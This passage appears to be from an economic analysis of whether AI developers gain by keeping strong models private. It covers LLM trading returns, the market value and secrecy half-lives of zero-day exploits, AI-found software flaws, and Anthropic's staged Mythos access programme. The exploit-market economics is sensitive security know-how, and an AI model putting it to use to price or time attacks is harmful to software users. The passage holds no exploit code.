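Most of the price change happens before anyone can trade on it. Four-fifths of the headlines came out while the market was closed, and prices had usually jumped by the time it opened. A portfolio that bought stocks with good news and shorted those with bad news would have gained from that jump on 93% of days, but only someone who knew the news in advance could have held it. Other traders could profit only from the drift after the open. Taking the same positions at the open and exiting them that day made money on 58% of days and earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs.

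Traders usually judge such a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. It is the strategy's average return above the interest on cash, divided by the standard deviation of its returns and scaled to a year. The US stock market's ratio has been around 0.4 to 0.5 over the long run. The GPT-4 strategy's ratio was 2.97 over the whole period but fell steadily during it. The last column below gives the ratio's approximate standard error, one divided by the square root of the number of years of data.

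| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang think that traders' growing use of language models may have caused the decline, but they call the evidence only suggestive. They could not observe who was using the models, and other market conditions changed over the same years. The estimates are also imprecise. The fall from the first period to the last is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be pure chance, but none of the changes from one period to the next is clearly different from noise.

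The timing fits only partly. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the drop from 6.54 to 3.68 came almost entirely before most people had used a language model. It is hard to attribute so large an early fall to the funds that had started using language models sooner, even though GPT-3.5 came out in March 2022.

Nobody could have run this strategy with GPT-4 in 2021 or 2022, so the early figures are an estimate of what a developer might have earned by having such a model a year or more before everyone else. A weaker model would have earned much less. GPT-3.5 had a ratio of 1.66 over the full period, and the ratios for GPT-1, GPT-2 and BERT, an early Google model, were negative. But a more conventional statistical model, which learned from past price reactions to similar text, had a ratio of 2.53 on overnight news, so a firm without GPT-4 could have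 captured much of the same edge.

Trading costs would have taken much of the profit. The strategy replaces almost its whole portfolio every day, a turnover of about 190%. If buying and later selling a share costs 0.10% of its value, the daily cost is 1.9 × 0.10%, or 0.19%.

| Cost of buying and selling | Daily cost | Average daily return after costs | Total return over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
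| None | 0 | 0.34% | about 700% |
| 0.05% | 0.095% | 0.245% | over 300% |
| 0.10% | 0.19% | 0.15% | over 100% |
| 0.20% | 0.38% | −0.04% | a loss |

The break-even cost is about 0.18%, but it was probably much lower by early 2024. If the strategy was as volatile then as in the full period, a Sharpe ratio of 1.22 implies a daily return of about 0.14% before costs, and a trader paying more than 0.07% would have lost money.

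The strategy is also hard to scale up. A switch from a bad to a good verdict raised the day's return by about 0.17 percentage points for larger companies and 0.98 points for the smallest, whose shares are the hardest to trade in bulk. On an average day, the strategy short-sold only 20 companies. A fund with $20 million of purchases and $20 million of short sales would have made about $17 million a year before costs. To make $1 billion, it would have needed to short-sell about $58 million of shares in each of those 20 companies and buy them back the same day, which would move the prices against it.

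OpenAI would have received only a tiny share of any such profit, because processing the whole set of headlines would have cost roughly $1,000 at GPT-4's 2023 list prices, assuming about 150 tokens per headline.

### Many funds using the same model

Funds that use the same model may crowd into the same trades. *Trading with the Devil* (Zhang, 2025) proposes a way to measure this for foundation models, which are large models that one organisation trains and others adapt. Training one from scratch is expensive, so many trading firms would start from the same model, train it further on their own data and end up with similar predictions.

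Zhang's method repeatedly estimates the highest Sharpe ratio that any strategy built on a given model could achieve. If this maximum falls, the model's predictions match the market less well than before. If a firm's own strategy falls further below the maximum, its signals may have spread to other traders. A sudden fall in performance could also mean that someone has released a better model. Zhang applied the method to US shares and cryptocurrencies.

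It measures decay only indirectly. The estimate is based on how much the strategy's returns vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off, and it assumes that competition quickly removes other visible risks. The calculation does not include the number of traders using the model, and unrelated market changes could produce the same falling ceiling, so the method alone cannot determine V(n).

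Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, put the number of AI users directly into a formula. They define the alpha half-life, h, as the time a trading signal takes to lose half its strength:

h(φ) = ln 2 / [θ + δ(φ)], where δ(φ) = Nφρa / λ(φ).

Here θ is the rate at which the signal would fade without AI, and δ is the extra decay that AI causes. This decay grows with the number of institutions (N), the share of them using AI (φ), and the similarity of their signals (ρ). It also depends on the effect of trades on prices (λ) and another trading parameter (a).

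They set θ, the decay rate without AI, at 0.012 a month, based on McLean and Pontiff's results. That gives a half-life of ln 2/0.012, or about 58 months. They estimate that 70% of institutions now use AI and set ρ at 0.6, which shortens the half-life to 18 months. This corresponds to a total decay rate of 0.0385 a month, so AI accounts for more than two-thirds of the decay.

The shorter half-life would greatly reduce the value to a developer of an edge that others can copy. If profits decay at a constant rate, total future profits, ignoring interest, equal the initial monthly profit times h/ln 2, where h is the half-life in months. That is about 83 months of initial profit with the longer half-life and 26 months with the shorter one.

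In this formula, each additional adopter shortens the half-life by less than the one before. If λ stays fixed, raising φ from zero to 35% cuts the half-life from 58 months to about 27, and raising it to 70% cuts only another 9 months. The curve Meng and Chen derive is convex, which contradicts their description of each additional adopter as shortening the half-life at an increasing rate.

These half-lives come from a model, and nobody has measured them in trading records. The paper's tests of the model are simulations. For example, its finding that institutions' portfolios became 42% more similar between 2013 and 2024 is based on simulated portfolios, which Meng and Chen calibrated to the holdings reports that large US investment managers file each quarter. Such a simulation can show that the theory is consistent with the broad pattern of those reports, but the theory's assumptions are built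 into it.

Evidence from real funds is more encouraging for AI users. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng et al., 2024) found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2% to 4% more alpha a year than funds that did not. But adoption was at an early stage, and skilled funds may have adopted sooner. Meng and Chen cite an industry survey in which 91% of asset managers were using AI or planned to, so using AI no longer sets a fund apart.

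### Can general-purpose models trade?

In October and November 2025, the start-up Nof1 ran a public contest, Alpha Arena, in which six AI models each traded cryptocurrency futures with $10,000 of real money. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22%, and DeepSeek's model gained about 5%. The models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic lost between roughly 30% and 63%.

Those results are weak evidence about skill. A trader's Sharpe ratio has to be about two standard errors above zero before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. That takes about four years of data if the true ratio is 1, which is good, and one year if it is 2. Alpha Arena's first season lasted about two and a half weeks, so only a ratio above 9 would have been hard to attribute to luck. The models that competed are also well behind current ones.

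In *AlphaCrafter*, Yuan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) let newer models run a more complete trading system. One group of agents proposes formulas that might predict share prices and tests them on past data. Another agent judges the state of the market and selects formulas that suit it, and a third turns them into a portfolio. The system assumes that formulas lose predictive power over time, so it retests each one every 90 days and discards those that no longer work.

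The system used GPT 5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to trade shares in large US and Chinese companies. Yuan and colleagues report better returns for the risk than the rival methods they tried. Their main test covers January 2024 to February 2026. Because the models may have memorized some of what happened in those years, the researchers hid the companies' names. A second test used live market data from March to June 2026, which the models could not have memorized, but it lasted only 73 trading days in the US, too short to confirm a Sharpe ratio below about 3.7.

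The more important result for AI developers may be that performance varied less between models in this system than in others. If a well-designed system narrows the gap between developers' models, more of the trading profit should go to the system's designer, who can buy the cheapest model that works.

Optiver's *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* reports that the trading firm gave language models its intern exam, on which the median intern scores 61%. The models did about as well as the interns in many areas. They could price simple bets, work out fair values and explain the danger of trading with someone better informed.

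The models did worse in a simulation that Optiver uses to assess traders after six months in the job. A model would often adjust its price correctly after one piece of news, make a trade, and then fail to adjust to later news. Some models identified another participant as better informed but still traded with them at a loss. The models also tended to bet less than their own estimates justified. Newer models did better than older ones on both tests, so these weaknesses may not last. Optiver already uses language models widely for analysis and prototyping. But its traders work with far more data than exam questions contain, and a model that passed the simulation would still need access to that data.

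### Trading firms that train their own models

Some of the largest trading firms are building their own AI models. Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI* reports that Jane Street, a New York firm that trades securities with its own money, has bought $6 billion of computing power from the cloud company CoreWeave. Jane Street also owns a data centre in Texas and plans another. A competitor, Hudson River Trading, trains its models in a data centre inside a Norwegian mountain.

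These firms want models that turn years of market data into a price forecast for the next minute or two. According to Blockworks, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Anthropic's powerful Mythos, are not good enough at this. Jane Street's largest datasets run to petabytes (millions of gigabytes), and outsiders cannot train on them. The firm is also trying to create artificial data. One of its 2026 summer interns worked on the title question of Jane Street's *Can you use autoregressive diffusion to generate market data?* (2026). Autoregressive diffusion is a technique for generating new data that resembles real examples.

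Large models are too slow for some kinds of trading. Ron Minsky, who helps run technology at Jane Street, says that some of its strategies must respond to a message in under 100 nanoseconds. A large language model might take about a tenth of a second, a million times longer. Marc Khoury of Hudson River Trading says that language models are good at predicting a minute ahead but too slow to make money from those predictions. Bigger models usually predict better but take longer to answer, and much of his work is finding the best compromise. A frontier model's advantage should therefore be greater in trades that last hours, days or longer, where speed matters less.

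Liang Wenfeng, who had co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose model came second in Alpha Arena, in 2023 with the fund's backing. High-Flyer had already bought thousands of AI chips for its trading research. DeepSeek then released its main language models with open weights, although High-Flyer could have traded with them in private. DeepSeek's owners evidently did not expect to lose more in trading profits by publishing a strong general-purpose model than they would gain from it. High-Flyer has not, however, published its trading strategies.

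Claims that an AI developer already trades for itself are rumour unless a company filing, a regulator or a court record confirms them. Funds run by former employees can easily start such rumours. The best known is Situational Awareness, run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Herbst-Bayliss, Saini and Sen reported for Reuters that it lost 67% of its portfolio's value in July 2026, after AI shares fell, and had to sell most of its $16 billion of listed shares. It was an outside fund betting on the AI industry, so its earlier gains and this loss don't show how well a developer could trade with a private model.

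### Trading revenue compared with AI revenue

Jane Street's revenue gives a rough idea of the most a firm can bring in from trading. It made $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025 with 3,500 employees, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). That was a Wall Street record and 11% more than JPMorgan Chase, the next highest. Its 2026 trading revenue had passed $40 billion by mid-August, according to Fortune (2026).

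Early in 2026, this was much more than an AI developer earned. Jane Street's first-quarter revenue was $16.1 billion, while Sacra puts Anthropic's at $4.7 billion. But Anthropic's revenue rose to $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17.0 billion in the third. Its third-quarter revenue a year earlier was only $1.4 billion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). Growth has since slowed (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026), but Anthropic's sales are now running at an annual rate of about twice Jane Street's 2025 revenue. An older figure puts OpenAI's revenue at $25 billion a year (Muppidi, *The Math Behind Anthropic’s Mad Revenue Growth*).

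Trading is still much more profitable than AI development. Jane Street made $10.3 billion in profit in the first quarter, 64% of its revenue. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but returned to a loss in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing power (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At Jane Street's margin, a developer would need $15.6 billion of trading revenue to make $10 billion in profit, or about 8% of the trading industry's estimated $200 billion a year.

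Jane Street's margin probably overstates how profitable its trading is, though. Bloomberg notes that the rising value of the firm's stakes in private companies has lifted its profits. The firm's trading revenue also comes from many strategies, and one AI edge would replace only some of them. In the previous section's hypothetical example, a developer with no weaker version to sell needed an edge worth about $17 billion a year to a lone trader, which is 43% of Jane Street's trading revenue in 2025.

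A single strategy can be very valuable, but not on that scale. In 2024 Jane Street sued another investment firm, Millennium Management, alleging that two traders who had moved there took a secret strategy for trading Indian options. Employees who know a strategy can take it with them when they leave. Jane Street said the strategy earned about $1 billion in 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *Jane Street Capital*. A developer would need 17 strategies that profitable to reach the threshold, or a model good enough to find them.

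The spread of AI has not reduced trading profits at Jane Street so far. Turner Batty, a partner at the firm, wrote in August that its short-term trading seemed "more profitable than ever", eFinancialCareers reports. This is consistent with alpha decay, since individual methods can fade while a firm keeps finding new ones. Volatile markets also raise trading profits, for the same reason that total profit in Kyle's model rises with σ and s. But Jane Street's profitability is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has already competed away most of the industry's gains.

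### What a developer would still need

A developer that wanted to trade with its own model would have to buy or build four things that established firms already have:

- Data. Public news and company reports are cheap, but detailed records of past orders and trades are not, and a trading firm also has years of records of how its own orders moved prices.
- Execution. The headline strategy makes or loses money depending on a few hundredths of a percentage point in costs. A newcomer would need connections to exchanges, people who know how to split up large orders, and fast conventional software for the many decisions that a language model is too slow to make.
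- Capital. Sen, writing for Reuters, explains that Jane Street uses its own money and can therefore take large positions and hold them until they pay off. It can also survive a bad month. In July 2026 it lost about $15 billion, of which its stake in Situational Awareness accounted for up to $7 billion. Anthropic has raised a great deal of money, but it has also committed itself to $895.4 billion of spending on computing power, as Rijo reports.
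- Compliance with market law. Companies enter unpublished accounts and merger plans into AI models, and in the United States it can be fraud to trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. A developer would have to keep its traders away from customers' data and convince the customers that it had. It would also know before the public when its own new models might move other companies' shares. Even experienced firms get into trouble with regulators. In July 2025 India's barred Jane Street from its securities markets under an interim order, alleging manipulation, which the firm denied.

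Capital is probably the easiest of these for a large developer to find. Execution and compliance take longer to build because they depend on experienced staff and on the trust of exchanges, regulators and customers. A developer that starts on them only after training the model may use up most of its lead.

A partnership with a trading firm would avoid most of that delay. But the firm would pay only for what the developer's model adds to its own models, and it could ask several developers for offers. The developer would have the most bargaining power if its model were clearly better at slower trades that depend on reading and reasoning, such as those based on the effects of a merger or a clinical trial. Trading firms' own models and data are hardest to beat in short-term price forecasting.

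## How long secret software flaws keep their value

An exploit can lose most of its value on the day the software's maker releases a patch, whereas a trading method usually loses its value over months or years as competitors adopt it. How much a developer could earn by keeping a flaw-finding model private therefore depends on how long the flaws stay secret.

### What ends a flaw's life, and why buyers want exclusivity

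An exploit is worth most while its flaw is a zero-day, since no target can have installed a fix. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, calls a flaw a "wasting option on access", because it loses value as time passes even if nobody uses it. Several things can end its life:

- The maker finds the flaw and issues a patch.
- The maker rewrites the code for some other reason and removes the flaw without noticing it.
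- Someone else finds the flaw and reports or publishes it.
- A victim or a security company notices an attack and works out how the attacker got in.
- Someone steals or leaks the exploit.

A flaw keeps some value after it becomes public, because many organisations install patches late. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in the first half of the year. That evidence dated from the day of publication or earlier for only 23% of them, and the median was 80 days after publication. A holder loses little by sharing a flaw once its secrecy is nearly over. In 2021 one Chinese group was exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email server before Microsoft knew about it, and several others joined in within 24 hours of the patch, according to Ellis.

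Buyers write these risks into their contracts. In 2015 someone leaked the emails of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, used them to reconstruct the company's purchases. Vitaliy Toropov, a freelance seller, charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale as for a shared one, but a broker asked $105,000 for exclusive use of a Firefox browser exploit and $84,000, only 20% less, for shared use.

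Toropov took about half of his price up front and the rest over the next two months, as long as nobody had patched the flaw. He sold one exploit for $39,000 in April 2015, but it lasted less than a month and he replaced it for free. Another, from January 2014, was still secret when the emails leaked about 18 months later. Netragard (2010), an American broker, demanded exclusivity from the researchers who supplied it and spread their payments over three months.

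Exclusivity also protects a buyer from exposure by other users. Let b be the exploit's yearly value to each user, h the yearly rate at which unrelated events end it, and u the rate that each user adds. With n users, it lasts 1/(h + nu) years on average, so

V(n) = nb/(h + nu).

The table uses invented figures: b is $100,000, and h and u are both 0.2 a year.

| Users | Average life | Gain to each user | V(n) | V(n) if each user has a 30% chance of reporting the flaw at once |
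|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 years | $250,000 | $250,000 | $175,000 |
| 2 | 1.7 years | $167,000 | $333,000 | $163,000 |
| 5 | 10 months | $83,000 | $417,000 | $70,000 |

A sole user gains three times as much as each of five users, the same ratio as between Toropov's prices. But the five together gain more than the sole user would, so a seller can profit by selling to several attackers who are not rivals. If some holders would rather see the flaw fixed, the total gain falls as soon as a second person has it (last column). An exploit's value depends more on keeping it from people who would report it than on keeping the number of attackers small.

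### RAND's measurements, 2002–2016

The best historical data come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study that Ablon led for RAND, an American research institute. She examined 207 exploits that a private research group had built between 2002 and 2016. More than half of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so she couldn't just average their lifetimes. Instead she used survival analysis, as medical researchers do when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

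The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.53. In the median year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws that the group held. The figure was 0.87% for the median 90-day period and 40% for the whole 14 years.

If the chance of rediscovery is a constant 5.7% a year, the share of flaws still secret after t years is 0.943^t. Half remain when

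t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.943 ≈ 11.8 years.

This half-life of about 12 years is longer than the 6.9-year average life, partly because the average includes flaws that became public in other ways. The true rate also varied. A rate of 0.87% every 90 days compounds to 3.5% a year, which would make the half-life nearly 20 years.

Ablon warned that her results apply only to similar collections of flaws. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary 2017), a commentary on whether governments should disclose the flaws they hold, adds that the study measured how often flaws became public. A spy agency would also want to know how often a rival finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. That could happen less often than public disclosure if the agency and its rival search different software. The study also did not account for the theft of flaws.

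Some practitioners reported much shorter lives. Logan Brown, whose company Exodus Intelligence sold zero-days, told Motherboard that the average was closer to one year, with a range from one month to three years (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). If flaws are lost at a constant rate, an average life of one year means a half-life of about eight months. Ellis thinks RAND's figures almost certainly overstate how long flaws last in 2026.

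### Rediscovery rates in 2026

In spring 2026, open-source software maintainers debated whether embargoes still made sense. An embargo is an agreed period in which a report of a flaw stays private while the maintainers write a fix. Some maintainers argued that they should treat any flaw found with a public language model as already known, since the model would probably give the next person a similar answer.

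Lang (2026), who works on encryption software at Red Hat, said that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during the embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026), a Linux kernel maintainer, saw duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Neither said what share of reports were duplicates, but Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that "maybe a third" of valid security flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once.

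Bagnall didn't say over what period, so any half-life depends on the period assumed. In the same discussion, Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for several large projects, mentioned a maximum embargo of 90 days. Reasonable assumptions range from those 90 days to a year. The table accounts only for rediscovery, not interest. Its last column assumes that an exploit earns $1 million a year for as long as it stays secret.

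| Rate of rediscovery | Half-life | Chance of staying secret for a year | Expected total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (RAND) | 11.8 years | 94% | $17.0 million |
| One-third a year | 1.7 years | 67% | $2.5 million |
| One-third every 90 days | 5 months | 19% | $0.6 million |

On these assumptions, rediscovery has cut an exploit's expected earnings by 85% to 96%. The comparison is loose because Ablon measured how often outsiders disclosed one group's flaws, while Bagnall estimated how often two people reported the same flaw to Samba. Duplicates are probably most common among flaws that popular tools find easily, so a skilled attacker's best flaws may last much longer.

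Duplicate reports may also understate the problem. Bachmeyer (2026) pointed out that someone else may have used the same tool, found the same flaw and told nobody.

One participant doubted that duplicates were common. ROI AI (2026), a company that uses AI to find flaws, had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. If a third of the flaws had been duplicates, the chance of seeing none in 12 would be (2/3)^12, or less than 1%. Either that project had a much lower duplicate rate than Samba, or its maintainers hadn't yet checked every report.

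### Public models and the Mythos findings

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong security skills, and gave it only to selected partners through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's published examples of the model's findings included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. If public models can find the same flaws, restricting one model does much less to keep them secret.

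The security company behind Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tried this with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy. Each model got three attempts at flaws in five programs:

| Program | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD (operating system) | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 3 of 3 |
| Botan (encryption library) | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 3 of 3 |
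| OpenBSD (operating system) | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg (video software) | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL (encryption library) | Partial | Partial |

Scanning a file cost less than $30, but Vidoc already knew which files contained the flaws. At $30 a file, scanning a program of 10,000 files would cost $300,000, so finding an unknown flaw can cost far more than confirming a known one. Vidoc also didn't try to build working exploits. It sells security tools, so it gains from the conclusion that customers need better tools more than they need Mythos.

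In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort of AISLE, another company that sells AI bug-finding, gave eight small, cheap models the piece of FreeBSD code that contained the flaw, and all eight spotted it. Only one fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw. When he later gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, only one correctly judged it safe in all three runs. Three reported a flaw every time, so their success on the original code doesn't show that they can tell flawed code from repaired code.

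A third company, Semgrep, had less success. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Semgrep told several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to look for flaws in the right FreeBSD and OpenBSD files. None correctly identified either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed to the right function. The same models may have done better in Vidoc's test because its system divided each file into small parts and gave each part to a separate agent.

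Public models can find some of these flaws if a good system directs them, but building exploits is harder. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development (plausibly 3 to 13). It found no comparably clear lead in finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at it and Glasswing's partners had also spent much more on searching. In one test of exploit building, Mythos took full control using 16 to 18 of 41 known browser flaws, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so with one or two.

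Better models also undermine the assumption of a constant half-life, because a new model can expose many old flaws at once. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, and that Mythos had found 271 of the flaws fixed in that month's version. Anyone with a secret stock of Firefox exploits could have lost much of it in a few weeks, even if it had shrunk slowly until then.

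### How many of these flaws attackers have used

Attackers have so far used few of the flaws that AI has helped to find. VulnCheck, which tracks attacks on software, counted 1,061 such flaws in two public datasets. It had evidence of attacks using 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws in the first half of 2026. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Anthropic had reported 23,019 findings through Glasswing. Of these, 126 had become entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, and attackers had used one.

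These figures cover a short period. Anthropic launched Glasswing in April, and Microsoft and OpenAI announced similar programmes in May, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). Evidence of attacks often appears months after a flaw becomes public. The number of published flaws is also still rising quickly. Microsoft's July update covered 622 flaws, three times the previous record, set in June.

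The count also cannot show how many flaws attackers have found with AI and kept to themselves. Most of the 1,061 are in the data because somebody chose to report them, which ended their value as secrets. VulnCheck's result is therefore reassuring about attacks that follow disclosure, but it is little evidence of how much a private stock of flaws would be worth.

### What exploits sell for

Vlcek argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that exploit prices have risen. They should have fallen if AI had made secret flaws common. He puts the highest price for an exploit that takes over a modern phone without any action by its owner at $1.5 million in 2016, $2.5 million in 2019 and $7 million to $9 million today. He attributes the rise to AI finding the easy flaws for everyone, which makes the few that remain hidden more valuable. Vlcek runs AISLE, whose business depends on customers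 believing that ordinary AI models miss important flaws.

Most of the prices he and others quote are offers from brokers, who have an interest in attracting sellers. Crowdfense, a Dubai broker, advertised $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits in 2024 and up to $5 million for Android. SecurityWeek reports that another broker, Operation Zero, has offered up to $20 million. Operation Zero's chief executive said that competitors probably pay more than the prices on their outdated public lists.

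Confirmed sales are rarer than offers and usually much smaller. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) classes brokers' lists as "offer only" and gives more weight to payments such as the $900,000 that the company Azimuth received for its work on an iPhone in the San Bernardino case. Ellis contrasts the $20 million offer with a sale at about $162,000 per exploit. Those exploits may have been less powerful than the kind the offer described, which may explain some of the difference.

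The timing also weakens Vlcek's argument, because much of the rise happened before Mythos. Pesoli and colleagues cite people in the industry who attribute the rise to better defences on phones, which make exploits slower and harder to build. ForkLog adds that faster updates from Apple and Google have shortened exploits' lives. A shorter life should reduce what a buyer will pay for any one exploit, but a smaller supply can push the price up.

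Phone exploits can sell for high prices even if flaws are cheap to find, because building an exploit takes more than a flaw. iVerify, a phone-security company, points out that the methods for turning flaws into working iPhone exploits are still mostly private. Reliable sales figures from after April 2026 would be much better evidence of how AI has affected the market.

### A flaw, a model and a fix

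The benefit of secrecy differs for a single flaw, a model that finds flaws, and a fix. A flaw's value to attackers depends on secrecy, so if others now rediscover flaws much faster, someone holding one has more reason to use or sell it soon than to save it for later.

A model can find new flaws to replace those that lose their value. If it finds 100 usable flaws a year, its owner's secret stock eventually levels off at about 250 if the half-life is 1.7 years, or about 60 if it is five months. An attacker therefore gains more from being the only one with the model than from any one flaw. That advantage shrinks as defenders get models that find the same flaws, although a lead in building exploits may last longer than a lead in finding flaws.

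A fix protects each defender who installs it, no matter who else has it, so an AI developer has a good reason to sell a flaw-finding model widely to companies with their own private code. Shared code is less profitable for the developer because once one customer has found and reported a flaw in an open-source library, everyone else can get the fix without paying for another scan.

Keeping a model private to sell exploits would earn a developer far too little to justify giving up ordinary sales. ForkLog reports that Crowdfense set aside $30 million in 2024 to buy exploits, which is about four hours of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Even 100 exploits a year at $9 million each would bring in only about five days' revenue, and selling that many would probably lower the price. The developer would also be helping attackers break into software its own customers use.

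A developer may still restrict such a model for security reasons. Anthropic expects defenders to benefit most in the long run but thinks attackers could gain first if developers release these models carelessly. It therefore gave Mythos Preview to a limited group so they could start repairs. If outsiders rediscover half of the remaining flaws every five months, they will find about 60% of them during a seven-month head start. Defenders would have to make most of their repairs early in that period.

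Fixing flaws may be harder to speed up than finding them. Pesoli and colleagues separate the cost of generating possible flaws from the cost of checking them. Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports for $30 each, an expert spends two hours on each at $100 an hour, and a tenth turn out to be genuine. Each genuine flaw then costs $2,300 to find, $300 for the model and $2,000 for the expert, and someone still has to write, test and distribute the fix. Stanley described his projects' processes as "bursting at the seams" because of the number of reports. Giving more people access to the model would produce more reports, but it would shorten the queue only if maintainers also had more help with checking and repairs.

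## Restricted releases and exclusive partners

Developers that limit a model for safety and those that limit it for profit start in much the same way, by giving access to a few organisations and refusing everyone else. The differences appear in the terms of access and how they change. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the best-documented example, began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. Two months later, Anthropic was selling the public a filtered model of the same class.

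### Project Glasswing, April to November 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners. They are the technology companies Microsoft, Apple, Google, NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

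Partners could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected them to scan code, test finished programs without the source code, and stage attacks on their own networks. It offered them up to $100 million of free usage, and after the preview period they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Those prices were five times those of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

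Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Of the 1,752 that people had checked, about 91% were genuine and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

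Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that figure presumably covers only flaws that already had patches, so the rest will take longer.

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. The main criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's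 *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic soon had to suspend both models under a US government order, but later restored them.

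| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Price per million tokens (input/output) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations (Mythos Preview) | Free credits, then $25/$125 |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | The same |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5); Glasswing members (Mythos 5) | $10/$50 for both |
| 21 August | Business customers, through a code-scanning product that runs Mythos 5 | Not comparable |
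| 6 October | Security professionals who pass checks (Mythos 5.1) | Not announced with the programme |
| 9 November | The public (Fable 5.2); approved security and life-science organisations (Mythos 5.2) | $8/$40 for both |

In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. The November prices come from TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory. On 30 November, Anthropic opened its Mythos models to verified US public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders*, 2026).

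In October, Anthropic replaced its list of chosen partners with an application process called the *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a flaw is real. Individuals can apply for this tier with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access lets up to 75 users per organisation build exploits and stage authorised attacks. Specialized Access, for up to 25 users, covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Glasswing's members moved into this tier.

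### Verifying many users instead of choosing a few

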